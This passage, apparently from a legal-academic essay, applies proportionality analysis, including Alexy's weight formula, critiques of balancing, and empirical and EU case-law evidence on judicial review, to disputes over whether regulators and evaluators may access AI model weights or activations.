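In the *Titanic* case, the magazine later called the officer a "cripple", which the court considered a serious violation of his personality rights. The damages for that insult were also a serious interference, so the two sides tied, and the court let the damages stand.

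Alexy's reading of a German judgment on cannabis allows for another. The court upheld the criminal ban, although it found the legislature's assumptions about the need for it only plausible. The interference with liberty was certain. Even if the dangers to public health were serious, the formula gives

(*I*₁ × 1) / (4 × 1/2) = *I*₁/2

The ban could survive only if this value was no greater than 1. Alexy concludes that the court must have considered the interference moderate at most. If it was moderate, the value was exactly 1 and the ban survived.

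In a dispute over access, a tie (a result of 1) favours whoever makes the decision. If the Commission demanded a copy of the weights and the result was 1, its demand would pass this step. If a developer and an evaluator had agreed to use the test and left discretion with the developer, the developer could refuse at 1, but would have to hand over the copy if better evidence of the safety gain lowered the result to 0.5. The Commission's demand would pass at either result.

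The same applies to the dispute over whether access or secrecy is the intrusion. Treating secrecy as the intrusion inverts the formula, so 0.25 becomes 4, but the heavier side stays the same. A tie remains at 1, but the developer's secrecy now stands because nothing outweighs it. Within the formula, the choice of baseline changes the outcome only when the two sides are equal.

### When stolen weights harm the public

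Public safety, which has so far counted only in favour of access, can also count against it. According to RAND, someone who steals the weights can use the model without restrictions if they have computing power and know the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. A theft could therefore harm the same people the evaluation is supposed to protect.

That harm belongs in the top half of the formula, beside the developer's losses. Alexy notes that a conflict among more than two principles requires a longer formula. A simple extension for this second kind of loss is to add another product:

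*W* = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁ + *I*₃ × *W*₂ × *R*₃) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

Here *I*₃ is the harm to the public from a theft and *R*₃ is the reliability of the assumption that it would occur. The abstract weight is again *W*₂, because the principle is still public safety. Suppose the harm would be serious but the assumption is only not evidently false, since someone would have to steal the weights and the model would have to be dangerous in the thief's hands. The original tie becomes

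(4 + 4 × 4 × 1/4) / 4 = 8/4 = 2

The copy is now disproportionate. Even if better evidence raised *R*₂ to 1/2, the result would only fall back to 1.

Including this harm also weakens the argument that more dangerous models justify handing over more. Let *d* stand for how dangerous the model is, and use it for both *I*₂ and *I*₃, since a dangerous model is worse to leave untested and also worse to lose. With the developer's own losses still at 4 and *W*₂ at 4,

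*W* = (4 + 4*dR*₃) / (4*dR*₂) = 1/(*dR*₂) + *R*₃/*R*₂

As *d* rises, the first part shrinks but the second stays the same. If the evidence that theft would harm the public is at least as good as the evidence that a copy would improve safety, *W* stays above 1 however dangerous the model is. For activations on a hosted interface, the danger mostly strengthens the evaluator's case, because the weights are never handed over. If a leak through the interface would plausibly do light harm to the public, *W* would be (1 + 1 × 4 × 1/2)/4, or 0.75, and the access would still be justified.

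Discounting a harm for weak evidence can make a serious harm look minor. Under Alexy's reliability terms, a serious harm with weak evidence behind it scores 4 × 1/4, the same as a light harm that is certain. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out a similar problem with multiplying severity by probability, which can make a rare but extreme harm look minor. They argue that the AI Act implies looking at severity first. Removing all the reliability terms is a rough way to do this. The result for the copy then falls from 2 to 1.5, while the result for activations stays at 0.75, so neither outcome changes.

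## Whether balancing gives determinate answers

The weight formula justified giving evaluators access to activations through a hosted interface, but it produced a tie on whether to give them a copy of the model's weights. Critics of balancing doubt that such results mean anything. Some say the competing interests can't be measured on a common scale. Others say that Alexy's arithmetic is bogus, that balancing makes rights too easy to override, or that judges are the wrong people to do it. These objections need separate answers, and some matter much more than others for model access.

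### Lines and rocks

The most quoted complaint about balancing is Justice Antonin Scalia's, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bendix Autolite Corp. v. Midwesco Enterprises, Inc.* (1988). An Ohio law suspended the time limit for suing out-of-state companies that had no agent in Ohio to receive legal papers. A company that appointed an agent exposed itself to all kinds of lawsuits there. The majority weighed this burden on interstate commerce against Ohio's interests and struck the law down. Scalia agreed with the result but compared the weighing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

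His objection was narrower than this remark suggests. Most of his discussion of the weighing was about missing facts, such as how many extra lawsuits companies would face and how often the law helped anyone in Ohio. He also accepted that courts must balance when a state intrudes on individual liberty, and wanted to leave only the weighing of commerce to Congress.

The legal scholar Francisco Urbina defends a stronger version. He thinks that when one option is better for one value and a second option is better for another, there may be nothing further that makes either better overall, just as making a house bigger doesn't make it prettier. In a dispute over access, he could say that no amount of knowledge about a model's safety makes up for a loss of property, because the two are different kinds of thing.

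The philosopher Ruth Chang replies that people can compare things without a common unit. Mozart was more creative than a talentless painter, although nobody can measure music and painting on one scale of creativity. Suppose the painter improved in tiny steps until he was as good as Picasso. If no tiny step can make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart and Picasso are comparable too. The assumption about tiny steps is the weak point, because similar reasoning would show that removing one grain at a time never turns a heap of sand into something else.

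Even so, the first half of her argument shows that Urbina's version is too strong. If 1,000 more queries could reveal whether a model helps people make a pandemic virus, a developer could hardly justify refusing them on the ground that safety and computing costs have no common unit. The difficulty arises in closer cases, such as the choice between activations and on-site inspection.

In *Proportionality and Incommensurability* (2014), the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues that close cases are vague. One of his examples is a British rule that refused marriage visas unless both partners were at least 21. It was meant to deter forced marriages, but it also kept apart young couples who had married freely. The rule would clearly be disproportionate if it prevented almost no forced marriages, and clearly proportionate if it prevented a great many and hardly affected other couples. Between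 these extremes, he thinks, even someone who knew every fact might have no conclusive reason to prefer either answer.

Chang thinks instead that the options in a close case can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. Suppose a regulator can't say whether activations or inspection strikes the better balance. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would settle the matter, but few people would think that an inspection finishing an hour sooner does so.

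Endicott and Chang disagree about why close cases are hard, but both views imply that a decision-maker has more discretion than Alexy's formula suggests. Alexy allows discretion when the result is exactly 1. If comparisons can be vague, or options can be on a par, reasonable people could choose either option when the result is close to 1, and a court that calculated 0.9 should not treat that result as decisive.

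Petersen, in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, answers Scalia by pointing out that people constantly choose between things without a common unit, as legislators do when they decide whether the police may bug private homes. He adds that the criticism has practical force only if there is a convincing alternative, and Borowski agrees in *On Apples and Oranges*. That is a good reason to keep balancing for now, but it doesn't prove that balancing is rational, since every available method might be somewhat arbitrary.

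### Multiplying grades

Petersen agrees with the critics that the arithmetic in Alexy's formula doesn't work. The formula multiplies and divides grades of light, moderate and serious, but these grades are ordinal, which means they only put things in order. A four-star hotel, for example, is better than a two-star hotel, but it isn't twice as good. Multiplication and division make sense only on a ratio scale, such as length, where "twice as much" has a meaning. According to Petersen, Alexy concedes that nobody can measure constitutional values on a ratio scale.

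Alexy's defence is that the numbers merely represent judgements, which judges must support with plausible reasons. This works if any other numbers in the same order would give the same result. To test it on the request for a copy of the weights, keep light at 1 and moderate at 2, and let serious be *x* instead of 4. The original calculation becomes

*W* = (*x* × 2 × 1/2) / (*x* × *x* × 1/4) = 4/*x*

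The tie exists only because Alexy set *x* at 4. With the same evaluator, developer and model, counting serious as 3 gives 1.33, which makes the copy disproportionate, while counting it as 5 gives 0.8, which makes the copy justified.

The request for activations is different:

*W* = (1 × 2 × 1/2) / (2 × *x* × 1/2) = 1/*x*

This is below 1 for every *x* above 1. Deciding the request doesn't require arithmetic, because the evaluator's case is at least as strong on every factor. Refusal would harm safety more than access would harm the developer, safety has the greater abstract weight, and the evidence is equally reliable on both sides.

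For the copy, safety has the greater abstract weight, but the developer has better evidence. Grades that only indicate an order can't determine how far the better evidence makes up for the less important principle, so someone has to decide.

Including the public harm from stolen weights makes the verdict against the copy more secure. The result becomes 1 + 4/*x*, which is above 1 whatever *x* is. The harm from theft and the harm from refusal have the same grades, so their ratio is 1, and the developer's own loss adds 4/*x*. But if better evidence raised the reliability of the safety gain to 1/2, the result would be 1/2 + 2/*x*, and the choice of *x* would matter again.

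Alexy's defence therefore holds for activations and fails for the copy in its original form. Anyone who uses the formula should repeat the calculation with different numbers and rely only on verdicts that don't change. The grades still need justifying, since a court that misjudged how intrusive an interface is would get a stable but wrong answer.

Christoph Engel, a German legal scholar, proposed a way to avoid a common unit. As Petersen describes it, a court divides the gain *u* from a measure by the largest possible gain *U*, divides the cost *c* by the largest possible cost *C*, and approves the measure if

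*u*/*U* − *c*/*C* > *z*

where *z* is a threshold chosen beforehand. In Scalia's terms, the court compares the percentage added to the line with the percentage taken off the rock. Chapman (2013), in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Defeasibility*, agrees that such comparisons don't require commensurable values, though he thinks they leave open how much each percentage matters to the public. Petersen objects that the method assumes both values are equally important and requires percentages that nobody can measure.

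The ranking in the five-option example also depends on what counts as the worst possible burden. The highest effectiveness among the options is 85 and the highest burden is 9. With those maximums as denominators, the version without safeguards scores 0.71 − 0.22, or about 0.48, and inspection scores only 0.44. But if we set the worst burden a developer could suffer at 20, because losing its whole business would be much worse than lending out a copy, inspection scores 0.75 and the version without safeguards 0.61. Engel's method therefore still requires a value judgement to choose the denominator.

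### Rights that can be outweighed

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that balancing turns rights into interests like any other, which a court can sacrifice if the public gains enough. The constitutional scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis called proportionality an assault on human rights. Such critics worry about cases like *Otto-Preminger-Institut v Austria* (1994), in which the European Court of Human Rights allowed Austria to seize a film that mocked Christianity, after weighing the film-makers' freedom against the feelings of local Catholics. If people have a right to offend, the court shouldn't weigh the offence at all. Grégoire Webber, another critic, wants legislatures to define exactly what each right protects and courts to enforce that definition without further weighing.

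Alexy responds by doubling the value of each successive grade, which is meant to protect rights against severe interference. When one gain is weighed against one burden of equal abstract weight and reliability, doubling makes no difference, because the result depends only on which grade is higher. It matters when several small gains add up. On Alexy's scale of 1, 2 and 4, four light gains match one serious burden, while three would be enough on a scale of 1, 2 and 3. Enough small gains still override any right, as Habermas feared.

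Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, thinks that rights differ in importance and that judges can turn past decisions into rules for similar cases, so they needn't weigh everything afresh. Mattias Kumm, a constitutional scholar, would exclude some reasons before the weighing begins, such as racist or sectarian preferences, however many people hold them. He also accepts that balancing doesn't capture every moral limit. Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, distinguishes adding up interests from "balancing" in the looser sense of using moral argument to decide which side should prevail. Tsakyrakis's complaint is much stronger against adding up interests than against balancing in this looser sense.

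The critics also struggle to state an alternative that treats rights as absolute. Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher, described rights as trumps, but as Petersen notes, he allowed limits on them to protect competing rights or for other "compelling reasons". EU law takes a compromise position. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, any limit on a right must be proportionate and must also respect the right's essence, so some intrusions are unlawful whatever they achieve.

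This objection isn't very strong when a developer makes it, because governments routinely limit property and business rights through tax, safety rules and inspections. It is more serious for people who never agreed to the evaluation, such as users whose private conversations with a model an evaluator wants to read. Many small gains in knowledge shouldn't add up to a reason for exposing someone's medical history. An access agreement could exclude identifiable conversations from the start, as Kumm would exclude certain aims, and use balancing for what remains.

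### Who should do the weighing

Bernhard Schlink, a German constitutional scholar, thinks courts should stop after the necessity step. He sees choosing between competing values as a decision about what kind of society people want, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly but not judges.

Petersen doubts that stopping early avoids the problem. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case (1979), Germany had banned a French liqueur for containing too little alcohol, supposedly to protect consumers. The European Court of Justice thought a label stating the alcohol content would be enough. But a label protects consumers slightly less than a ban, because some shoppers won't read it. The court is less willing to accept labels when health is at stake, so its necessity step already involves some balancing, as Bilchitz would expect.

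Petersen's other example is pneumoencephalography, an extremely painful procedure that gave doctors a clearer picture of the brain. If investigators needed it to prosecute a minor offence, and no less painful method would work, it would pass the first three steps. Schlink agrees that using it would be wrong, but he would reject it at the legitimate-aim step. Petersen thinks this only moves the balancing to an earlier step.

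In the five-option example, a court that stopped after necessity would rule out only the copy. Whoever already had the power to choose could then pick any of the other four. In the EU, the Commission could demand inspection every time, while under a voluntary arrangement the developer could offer queries every time. Schlink's argument about voters supports deferring to a parliament that has written the level of access into law. It gives weaker support for deferring to unelected officials at the AI Office, and none for deferring to a company. Even parliaments can neglect minorities and favour well-funded lobbies, as Petersen points out, and AI developers can afford a good deal of lobbying.

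A court can also partly follow Schlink by rejecting only clear mismatches. British courts were once even more lenient and, under a 1948 judgment, would overturn a decision as unreasonable only if no reasonable authority could have made it. They later demanded more justification for serious interference with human rights. In the *Daly* case of 2001, the House of Lords rejected a policy that barred all prisoners from being present while guards examined their legal letters, because the prison could have excluded only those who had caused trouble. Judges seem to find lenient review hard to maintain when they care about the right at stake.

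### How legal experts apply the test

Schlink's worry is partly empirical, since judges' politics might influence how they balance. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) tested this on 331 Israeli legal experts, 166 of them master's students in law and 165 working in the public or private sector. Each read one of 16 randomly assigned versions of a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. The versions combined four descriptions of the plan's goal with four of its intrusion on rights. Participants judged the goal, the plan's effectiveness, whether it infringed rights as little as possible, and the balance between gain and harm. They then rated the plan's overall proportionality on a six-point scale.

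The table shows how much each successive change to the plan raised or lowered the probability that an expert would judge it proportionate.

| Change to the plan | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It aims to prevent an attack, not to punish one | +20.0 |
| The attack would be severe | −1.2 |
| The targets are senior | +7.6 |
| Arresting the targets isn't feasible | +13.6 |
| Their car is outside the urban area | +23.7 |
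| They are on a motorcycle instead of in a car | +1.9 |

Only the effects of prevention and of the car's location were clearly statistically significant, and the effect of ruling out arrest was borderline. Surprisingly, the severity of the attack made no difference, although it should affect how important the goal is. The wording or the sample size may explain this. If regulators were equally insensitive to severity, they might grant evaluators the same access to a mildly dangerous model as to a catastrophic one.

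Judgments also varied widely with political outlook. After adjustment for the other variables, the probability of judging a plan proportionate was 90.9 per cent for hawks, 78.1 per cent for people in the centre and 52.1 per cent for doves. The 38.8-point gap between hawks and doves is about as large as the combined effect of the three changes that made the plan less intrusive, which was 39.2 points. However, the researchers couldn't assign political views at random, so the evidence on politics is only correlational.

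The researchers found no sign that hawks and doves responded differently to the facts. Both groups were more likely to approve a plan when it put fewer bystanders at risk, although their baseline levels of approval differed. This counts against the strongest version of the incommensurability objection, because people who couldn't compare the two sides at all would have no reason to adjust their judgements so consistently.

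Requiring a plan to pass all four questions didn't make participants' judgements more sensitive to the facts or less dependent on politics. If anything, politics mattered slightly more. The requirement did make approval much less likely. The probability was 75.9 per cent on the balancing question alone and 45.2 per cent on all four, although the paper also gives the drop as 24 points, which would mean 51.9 per cent. Each participant answered all the questions, so the experiment couldn't show how people would judge if given only the balancing question. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues also suspect that facts would matter more and ideology less in real cases.

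Later experiments are more encouraging. In *Necessity or balancing*, Steiner, Netzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022) found strong evidence that policy decisions protect rights better when people apply the necessity test than when they balance benefit against harm. That gives Schlink some support, but protecting the right isn't always the correct answer, and in an access dispute it would usually mean less access. In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, van Aaken and Sarel (2022) compared administrative judges, law students and other students. Different descriptions of a case hardly affected the judges' proportionality decisions, although the judges showed other biases in unrelated decisions. This gives some hope that judges would resist a party's wording of an access dispute, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the law itself changes which side must justify its position.

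### Unknown facts and contested values

Hawks and doves in the Israeli experiment read the same descriptions, but they may have held different beliefs about whether such killings prevent attacks, so some of their disagreement could have been about facts. Parties to an access dispute may likewise appear to disagree about values when they disagree about how likely a theft is.

Liberty and security are hard to compare partly because they are different goods. In a dispute over a copy of the weights, public safety is at stake on both sides, because a theft can harm the public too. Let *q* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *g* the amount by which a copy raises the chance of catching the danger, and *t* the probability that someone steals the copy. *H* is the harm from releasing a dangerous model unnoticed, and *K* is the harm a thief would do with one. If catching the danger prevents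 *H*, and a stolen model does harm only if it is dangerous, the copy makes the public safer when

*q* × *g* × *H* > *q* × *t* × *K*

The probability *q* cancels, so the parties need only compare *g*/*t* with *K*/*H* and needn't agree on whether the model is dangerous. Suppose the copy raises the chance of detection by 15 percentage points, and a thief would do five times as much harm as an unnoticed release because the thief could remove the safeguards. The copy then makes the public safer if the risk of theft is below 3 per cent.

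The parties may not know whether the risk of theft is low enough to justify giving evaluators a copy of the model. If developers had given evaluators 50 copies of various models and none had been stolen, the observed rate of theft would be zero. Someone who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would estimate 1/52, or about 2 per cent. A cautious regulator might use the upper 95 per cent confidence limit, which is about 6 per cent. Only the first two estimates favour providing the copy, although all three rest on the same evidence.

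Gasiola and colleagues describe this problem in the classification of AI systems under the EU's AI Act. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation of probability suits them. A company that counts only the harms it has observed has a reason to collect less data. They recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. They also point out that a probability depends on how one defines the event. If each of 40 copies has an independent 1 per cent risk of theft, the risk of at least one theft is 33 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a developer would mislead a regulator by weighing the risk from 40 copies against the benefit of one evaluation.

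More evidence reduces this kind of indeterminacy. After 500 copies without a theft, the three estimates would be zero, 0.2 per cent and 0.6 per cent, and all would favour the copy. How cautious to be is a value judgement, but it matters less as the evidence improves. Developers should not hand out 500 copies just to learn the theft rate, but they could hire people to try to steal a dummy copy from an evaluator. Researchers could measure *g* by running the missing comparison between a copy and an interface.

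Evidence can't settle how much the developer's own losses should count. Suppose everyone agreed that a copy of the model carried a 2 per cent risk of costing the developer 10 billion dollars, an expected loss of 200 million. Someone would still have to decide how large a gain in public safety would justify that loss. Governments make similar decisions when they put a price on preventing a death to plan safer roads. The price gives officials a common unit, which makes their decisions more consistent. Surveys can show what people would pay, but not whether a company should bear the cost of protecting everyone else.

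The parties could find out which kind of disagreement they have by each writing down what they would accept at different levels of *g* and *t*. If the developer would hand over a copy at a theft risk below 1 per cent and the evaluator would withdraw its request above that level, they agree about values and need a security test. If the developer would refuse at any risk above zero, a security test is unlikely to help, and the parties need someone with the authority to decide.

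## How often courts find measures disproportionate, and at which step

In the EU, a court could have the final say in a dispute over model access. Legal scholars have counted how courts in several countries decide proportionality cases. Their counts suggest that judges seldom overturn a measure merely because they would have struck a different balance.

### Germany's turn to balancing

Germany's Constitutional Court has applied the proportionality test to legislation for longer than any other court. In *Balancing and Judicial Self-Empowerment*, Petersen (2014) examined 238 decisions from 1951 to 2012 in which the court struck down a law for violating individual liberties. He excluded equality, taxation, elections and a few other subjects, where the court uses a different test or none. The court relied on balancing only four times from 1951 to 1977, and another four times in 1978 and 1979.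 From 1978 to 2012, it relied on balancing in about a third of the cases, more than on any other ground.

In its early decades the court preferred to look for factual mistakes. It struck down a ban on sending live animals cash on delivery, which was meant to spare them a long journey home if the buyer refused to pay. Only a tiny fraction of shipments came back, some of them because they had gone to the wrong address. By 2008 the court was balancing interests even when it could have decided a case more easily at the necessity step. It did so with a law that required a married transgender woman to divorce before the state would recognise her gender, although Petersen considers this a textbook case for the necessity step.

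He thinks the court had to build up its standing first. Judges can't enforce their own rulings, so they depend on politicians fearing that they will lose votes if they ignore a ruling. A court that overrules parliament on a question of values looks political and risks losing that protection. The timing fits this theory, but German lawyers also grew more used to balancing over the same years, so the count can't show that the court's standing caused the change.

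Balancing in these cases was also more structured than the word suggests. *Alexy and the “German” Model of Proportionality* (Petersen, 2020) reports that more than 85 per cent of the decisions that struck down a law at the balancing step follow one or more of four patterns.

- *Shifting the cost.* The state of Hesse made publishers give libraries a free copy of everything they published. The court accepted the aim but wanted the state to compensate a publisher of expensive art books with small print runs.
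- *Inconsistency.* Courts had to announce publicly that they had declared someone legally incapable, supposedly to protect that person's business partners, but only if the cause was alcoholism or reckless spending. Those causes accounted for a tenth of cases, so the court suspected that the real purpose was to shame people.
- *Poor fit.* A law made hoof-care specialists train as fully as farriers. The court thought it was enough for them to know the other techniques in theory, since they could refer a horse to a farrier.
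- *Hardship.* The court upholds a rule but makes an exception for people it hits unusually hard. The art publisher is an example of this too, because Hesse didn't have to pay for cheap books.

If balancing decides a third of the cases and at most 15 per cent of those involve an open weighing of values, such weighing accounts for at most about 5 per cent of all the laws struck down since 1978. The figure is rough because the two studies cover slightly different periods and Petersen classified the cases himself. Most of the remaining cases concern criminal law or procedure, and in those the court narrowed the law but kept its main purpose intact.

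In Alexy's best-known examples, the court upheld the tobacco warnings and the cannabis ban, and corrected a lower court in the *Titanic* case. None of these decisions overturned a law. Petersen concludes that the weight formula describes fairly well how the court approves laws and settles disputes between private parties, but not how it overturns laws.

A developer could use all four patterns to challenge a demand for access, without asking a judge to decide how much safety is worth. It could ask the regulator to pay for a secure interface, or point out that a rival with an equally risky model faced no such demand. It could show that evaluators only need to search the training data, not receive the files, or argue that the demand is too burdensome for a company with ten employees.

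### Six courts compared

*Comparative and Empirical Insights into Judicial Practice* (Kremnitzer, Steiner and Lang, 2020) compares the highest courts of Canada, Germany, India, Israel, Poland and South Africa. Researchers in each country had coded a large sample of judgments, recording what happened at each step of the test. Three other chapters of the same book describe the pattern for individual courts: *Proportionality Analysis by the German Federal Constitutional Court* (2020), *Proportionality Analysis by the Canadian Supreme Court* (2020) and *Proportionality Analysis by the Israeli Supreme Court* (Kremnitzer, Steiner and Lang, 2020).

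| Court | Where measures mostly fail | What the court does at the other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Balancing, by a vast majority | Rarely finds a failure earlier, and in half of those cases goes on to balancing anyway |
| Canada | Necessity | Doesn't reach balancing about half the time |
| Israel | Before balancing, especially at necessity | Usually also finds the harm out of proportion to the benefit |

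The German row seems to contradict Petersen's figure of a third. The most likely explanation is that he counted every ground on which the court struck down a law, including some outside the test, such as upsetting people's legitimate expectations. The chapter's figures include only failures within the test.

Canadian measures fail at the first two steps more often than lawyers generally assume, but when they do, the court nearly always also finds that they fail at necessity. *Oakes*, the case that established the test in Canada, is unusual because the judges stopped once they found no rational connection.

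Judges in several countries don't take the steps strictly in order, according to *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019), the Israel Democracy Institute's summary of the six-country project. Some leave a step undecided, or let a measure pass while signalling doubts about it, then return to those doubts at the end. In most of the six countries, measures that fail typically fail both necessity and balancing. South Africa's Constitutional Court openly rejects the fixed sequence and makes one overall judgement. German courts are unusual in relying almost entirely on the last step.

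The project's leaders approve of combining the steps, provided that judges take each one seriously. Courts have a motive to combine them, because a judge who can point to a milder alternative as well as an excessive burden seems less political. A demand for model access may likewise fail because of several moderate flaws, none of which would have been enough alone.

### One failure under two names

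German measures rarely fail at necessity because the court reads that step narrowly and gives the legislature the benefit of the doubt when an alternative might work less well. The hoof-care law passed the necessity step because full training might have had a marginal benefit, but it failed at balancing because the burden outweighed that benefit. Petersen points out that a Canadian court could have reached the same result under minimal impairment.

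Canada's Supreme Court soon loosened its necessity test. *Oakes* required a law to impair a right as little as possible. Ten months later, in *Edwards Books* (1986), the same chief justice upheld a Sunday closing law for shops and asked only whether it impaired the right "as little as is reasonably possible". He considered letting shopkeepers open on Sundays if they closed on another day for religious reasons, but their employees would then have had little choice about working. He therefore had to judge whose interests mattered more as part of the necessity test.

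According to Moore (2023), hardly any law could pass minimal impairment if courts applied it strictly, so they sometimes relax it and are inconsistent about when. A 2016 judgment put more emphasis on the final step, and *R. v. K.R.J*, an article on the judgment, supports the change partly because it makes the court's reasoning more transparent.

This makes failure rates by step hard to compare. Suppose two courts hear the same 100 cases and strike down the same 20 measures. For 2 of these measures, a milder alternative would work equally well. For 16, it would work nearly as well. For the last 2, there is no good alternative but the burden is excessive. A court using the strict reading finds 2 failures at necessity and 18 among the 98 measures that reach balancing, a rate of 18 per cent. A court using the looser reading finds 18 failures at necessity and 2 among the remaining 82, a rate of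 2 per cent. The second court makes the same value judgements as the first, but it makes more of them at necessity, so its balancing rate understates them.

Choudhry (2006), in *So What is the Real Legacy of Oakes?*, thinks that arguments about strictness miss the central question in many Canadian cases, which is who should lose when the facts are uncertain. Governments often have to legislate before anyone can prove that a law will work. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on publishing opinion polls in the last three days of a federal election campaign, because the government had too little evidence that inaccurate polls misled voters. In 2004 it upheld limits on election advertising by outside groups, accepting that the government reasonably feared harm it couldn't prove. Choudhry says the court has neither recognised this question as central nor answered it consistently. A regulator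 asking a developer to give evaluators access to a model's activations would face the same uncertainty.

### Cases that never reach a court

The share of reviewed measures that a court strikes down is a poor guide to how often authorities act disproportionately, because most measures never come before a judge. Suppose an authority considers 100 measures. On its lawyers' advice, it drops 15 that would clearly fail, and nobody challenges 65 that would clearly pass. The other 20 are close cases, and the court strikes down 10 of them. That is 50 per cent of the measures the court reviewed, but only about 12 per cent of the 85 that the authority adopted.

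The model access disputes that reach judgment are likely to be an even more selective sample. The Commission supervises only a handful of frontier developers and will deal with each of them repeatedly, so both sides have reasons to settle. The Commission can narrow a request that looks weak, and a developer can agree to provide access through an interface to avoid a dispute over access to the weights. The few cases that are not settled will probably involve unusual demands or parties who are unusually unwilling to compromise.

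Petersen's counts also concern laws passed by parliaments. Petersen argues in *Proportionality and Judicial Activism* that the test gives courts in Canada, Germany and South Africa considerable discretion, but that they hold back from using it to make policy because of institutional constraints. The officials who demand access to a model are unelected, but they can claim to understand the technology better than judges do, and courts often defer to such claims.

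### How closely courts check

Intensity of review means how closely a court checks a decision-maker's judgement. Canada's Supreme Court gave one reason to vary it in *Irwin Toy* (1989), when it upheld Quebec's ban on advertising to children. The court thought judges could be fairly certain whether the state had chosen the least intrusive means when the state was prosecuting someone, but less certain when a legislature had to reconcile the claims of different groups. Since 2010 the court has struck down criminal statutes considerably more often than other statutes. A developer facing a safety regulator is more like the toy company in that case than like a criminal defendant.

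EU courts defer to complex technical assessments and usually check only whether the authority made a manifest error. Mougan and colleagues explain that regulators have some discretion where a court would be no better placed to redo the assessment in hindsight. They cite paragraph 13 of *TU München* (1991), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission "must have a power of appraisal" in such matters.

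But the Commission lost that case. The Technical University of Munich had bought a Japanese electron microscope, which it could import duty-free only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent. The Commission decided that a Dutch microscope was equivalent. The court annulled that decision because nothing showed that the Commission's experts knew the relevant fields, the university had no chance to put its case to them, and the Commission had not given adequate reasons. The court said in paragraph 14 that procedural safeguards matter even more when an authority has this kind of discretion. The authority must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, hear the person affected, and give adequate reasons.

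The court applied the same approach to the European Central Bank (ECB) in *Gauweiler* (2015). In 2012, during the eurozone's debt crisis, the bank had announced it was ready to buy the bonds of struggling governments. The judges gave it broad discretion because its choices were technical and depended on complex forecasts. Economists disagreed about the plan, but that alone didn't prove a manifest error. The court again required the decision-maker to examine the situation carefully and give adequate reasons, and this time it found that the bank had done so.

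Courts can still examine the evidence closely under lenient review. In 2005 the court upheld the annulment of a Commission decision that had blocked Tetra Laval, a maker of drinks cartons, from taking over a maker of equipment for plastic bottles. It said judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it can support the conclusions, even in complex economic assessments.

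*Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) concerned an EU directive that made telecoms companies store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The court said that the EU legislature's discretion depends on the subject, the right at stake, and the seriousness and purpose of the interference. It reviewed the directive strictly because the directive seriously interfered with the privacy of almost everyone in Europe. The court accepted that the records could help fight serious crime but found that the directive went further than strictly necessary. The directive covered people with no link to any crime, didn't require a court or independent body to approve access to the records, and didn't protect them well enough against misuse. The judges could identify these missing safeguards without weighing privacy against the benefit of solving crimes.

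The factors in that judgment suggest that the court would review a demand for activations leniently if the developer relied only on its property rights and business freedom. The court had already held in 2013 that public authorities may restrict business freedom in many ways for the public interest. If the Commission also demanded logs of users' conversations, the court would probably review that part much more strictly.

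Even if everyone agrees on the weights in Alexy's formula, the result can depend on how strictly the court reviews the measure. Under strict review, the court makes its own assessment and rejects a measure when *W* is above 1. Under lenient review, it looks for a manifest error and rejects a measure only when *W* is above some higher threshold *m*. Suppose *m* is 3. With the public harm from theft included, the request for a copy of the model's weights scored 2 and the request for activations scored 0.75. The request for a copy would fail strict review but survive lenient review, while the request for activations would survive both. Under lenient review, a developer's best hope against either request would be to challenge how the Commission reached its decision.

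### The bond-purchase conflict

In March 2015 the European Central Bank began buying government bonds to raise inflation towards 2 per cent. By late 2019 the programme's purchases had passed two trillion euros. Several groups of Germans complained to their Constitutional Court that the bank had gone beyond its job of setting monetary policy and into economic policy, which mainly belongs to national governments. EU institutions must use their powers proportionately, so in 2017 the German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the programme was lawful.

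In *Weiss* (2018) the Court of Justice upheld the European Central Bank's bond-buying programme. The judges found no manifest error in the bank's view that the purchases would raise inflation, and they saw no milder measure that would obviously have worked as well. When they weighed the interests, they looked mainly at the risk that central banks would lose money. They noted that the programme limited this risk, for example by capping the share of any one bond issue that central banks could hold.

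On 5 May 2020 the German court refused, by seven votes to one, to follow this ruling. It had never before declared that EU institutions had exceeded their powers. The court considered the *Weiss* analysis untenable because it ignored the purchases' wider economic effects, including those on savers' returns, house prices and weak companies that survived only because borrowing was cheap. Germany's central bank would have to leave the programme unless the ECB showed within three months that it had weighed these effects against its inflation target. Three days later the Court of Justice responded that it alone could rule that an EU institution had broken EU law.

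Two courts applied the same test to the same programme and reached opposite results. They disagreed about how closely to check the ECB's reasoning and which effects it had to consider. The German judges found only that the ECB hadn't explained enough for anyone to tell whether the programme was disproportionate. Neither court tried to work out how much inflation is worth in lost savings, so the split doesn't prove that balancing is arbitrary, as its critics might claim.

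The bank, which kept buying bonds throughout the dispute, then gave German institutions documents showing that it had considered the side effects. In July 2020 the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and in 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected applications to enforce its judgment further. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany for defying the Court of Justice, then dropped them in December 2021 after the German government promised to respect the primacy of EU law.

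### Attacking the reasons for a demand

These cases suggest that a developer challenging an access demand should concentrate on the Commission's reasons. The final weighing is hard to predict, and even experts agreed little about what was proportionate in the Israel Democracy Institute's experiments. Judges can more easily check whether the Commission considered a hosted interface, consulted people who understand model internals, and answered the developer's objections. If the Commission demanded a copy of the weights and discussed the developer's property but not the danger to the public if the weights were stolen, it could face the same kind of criticism that the German court made of the ECB.

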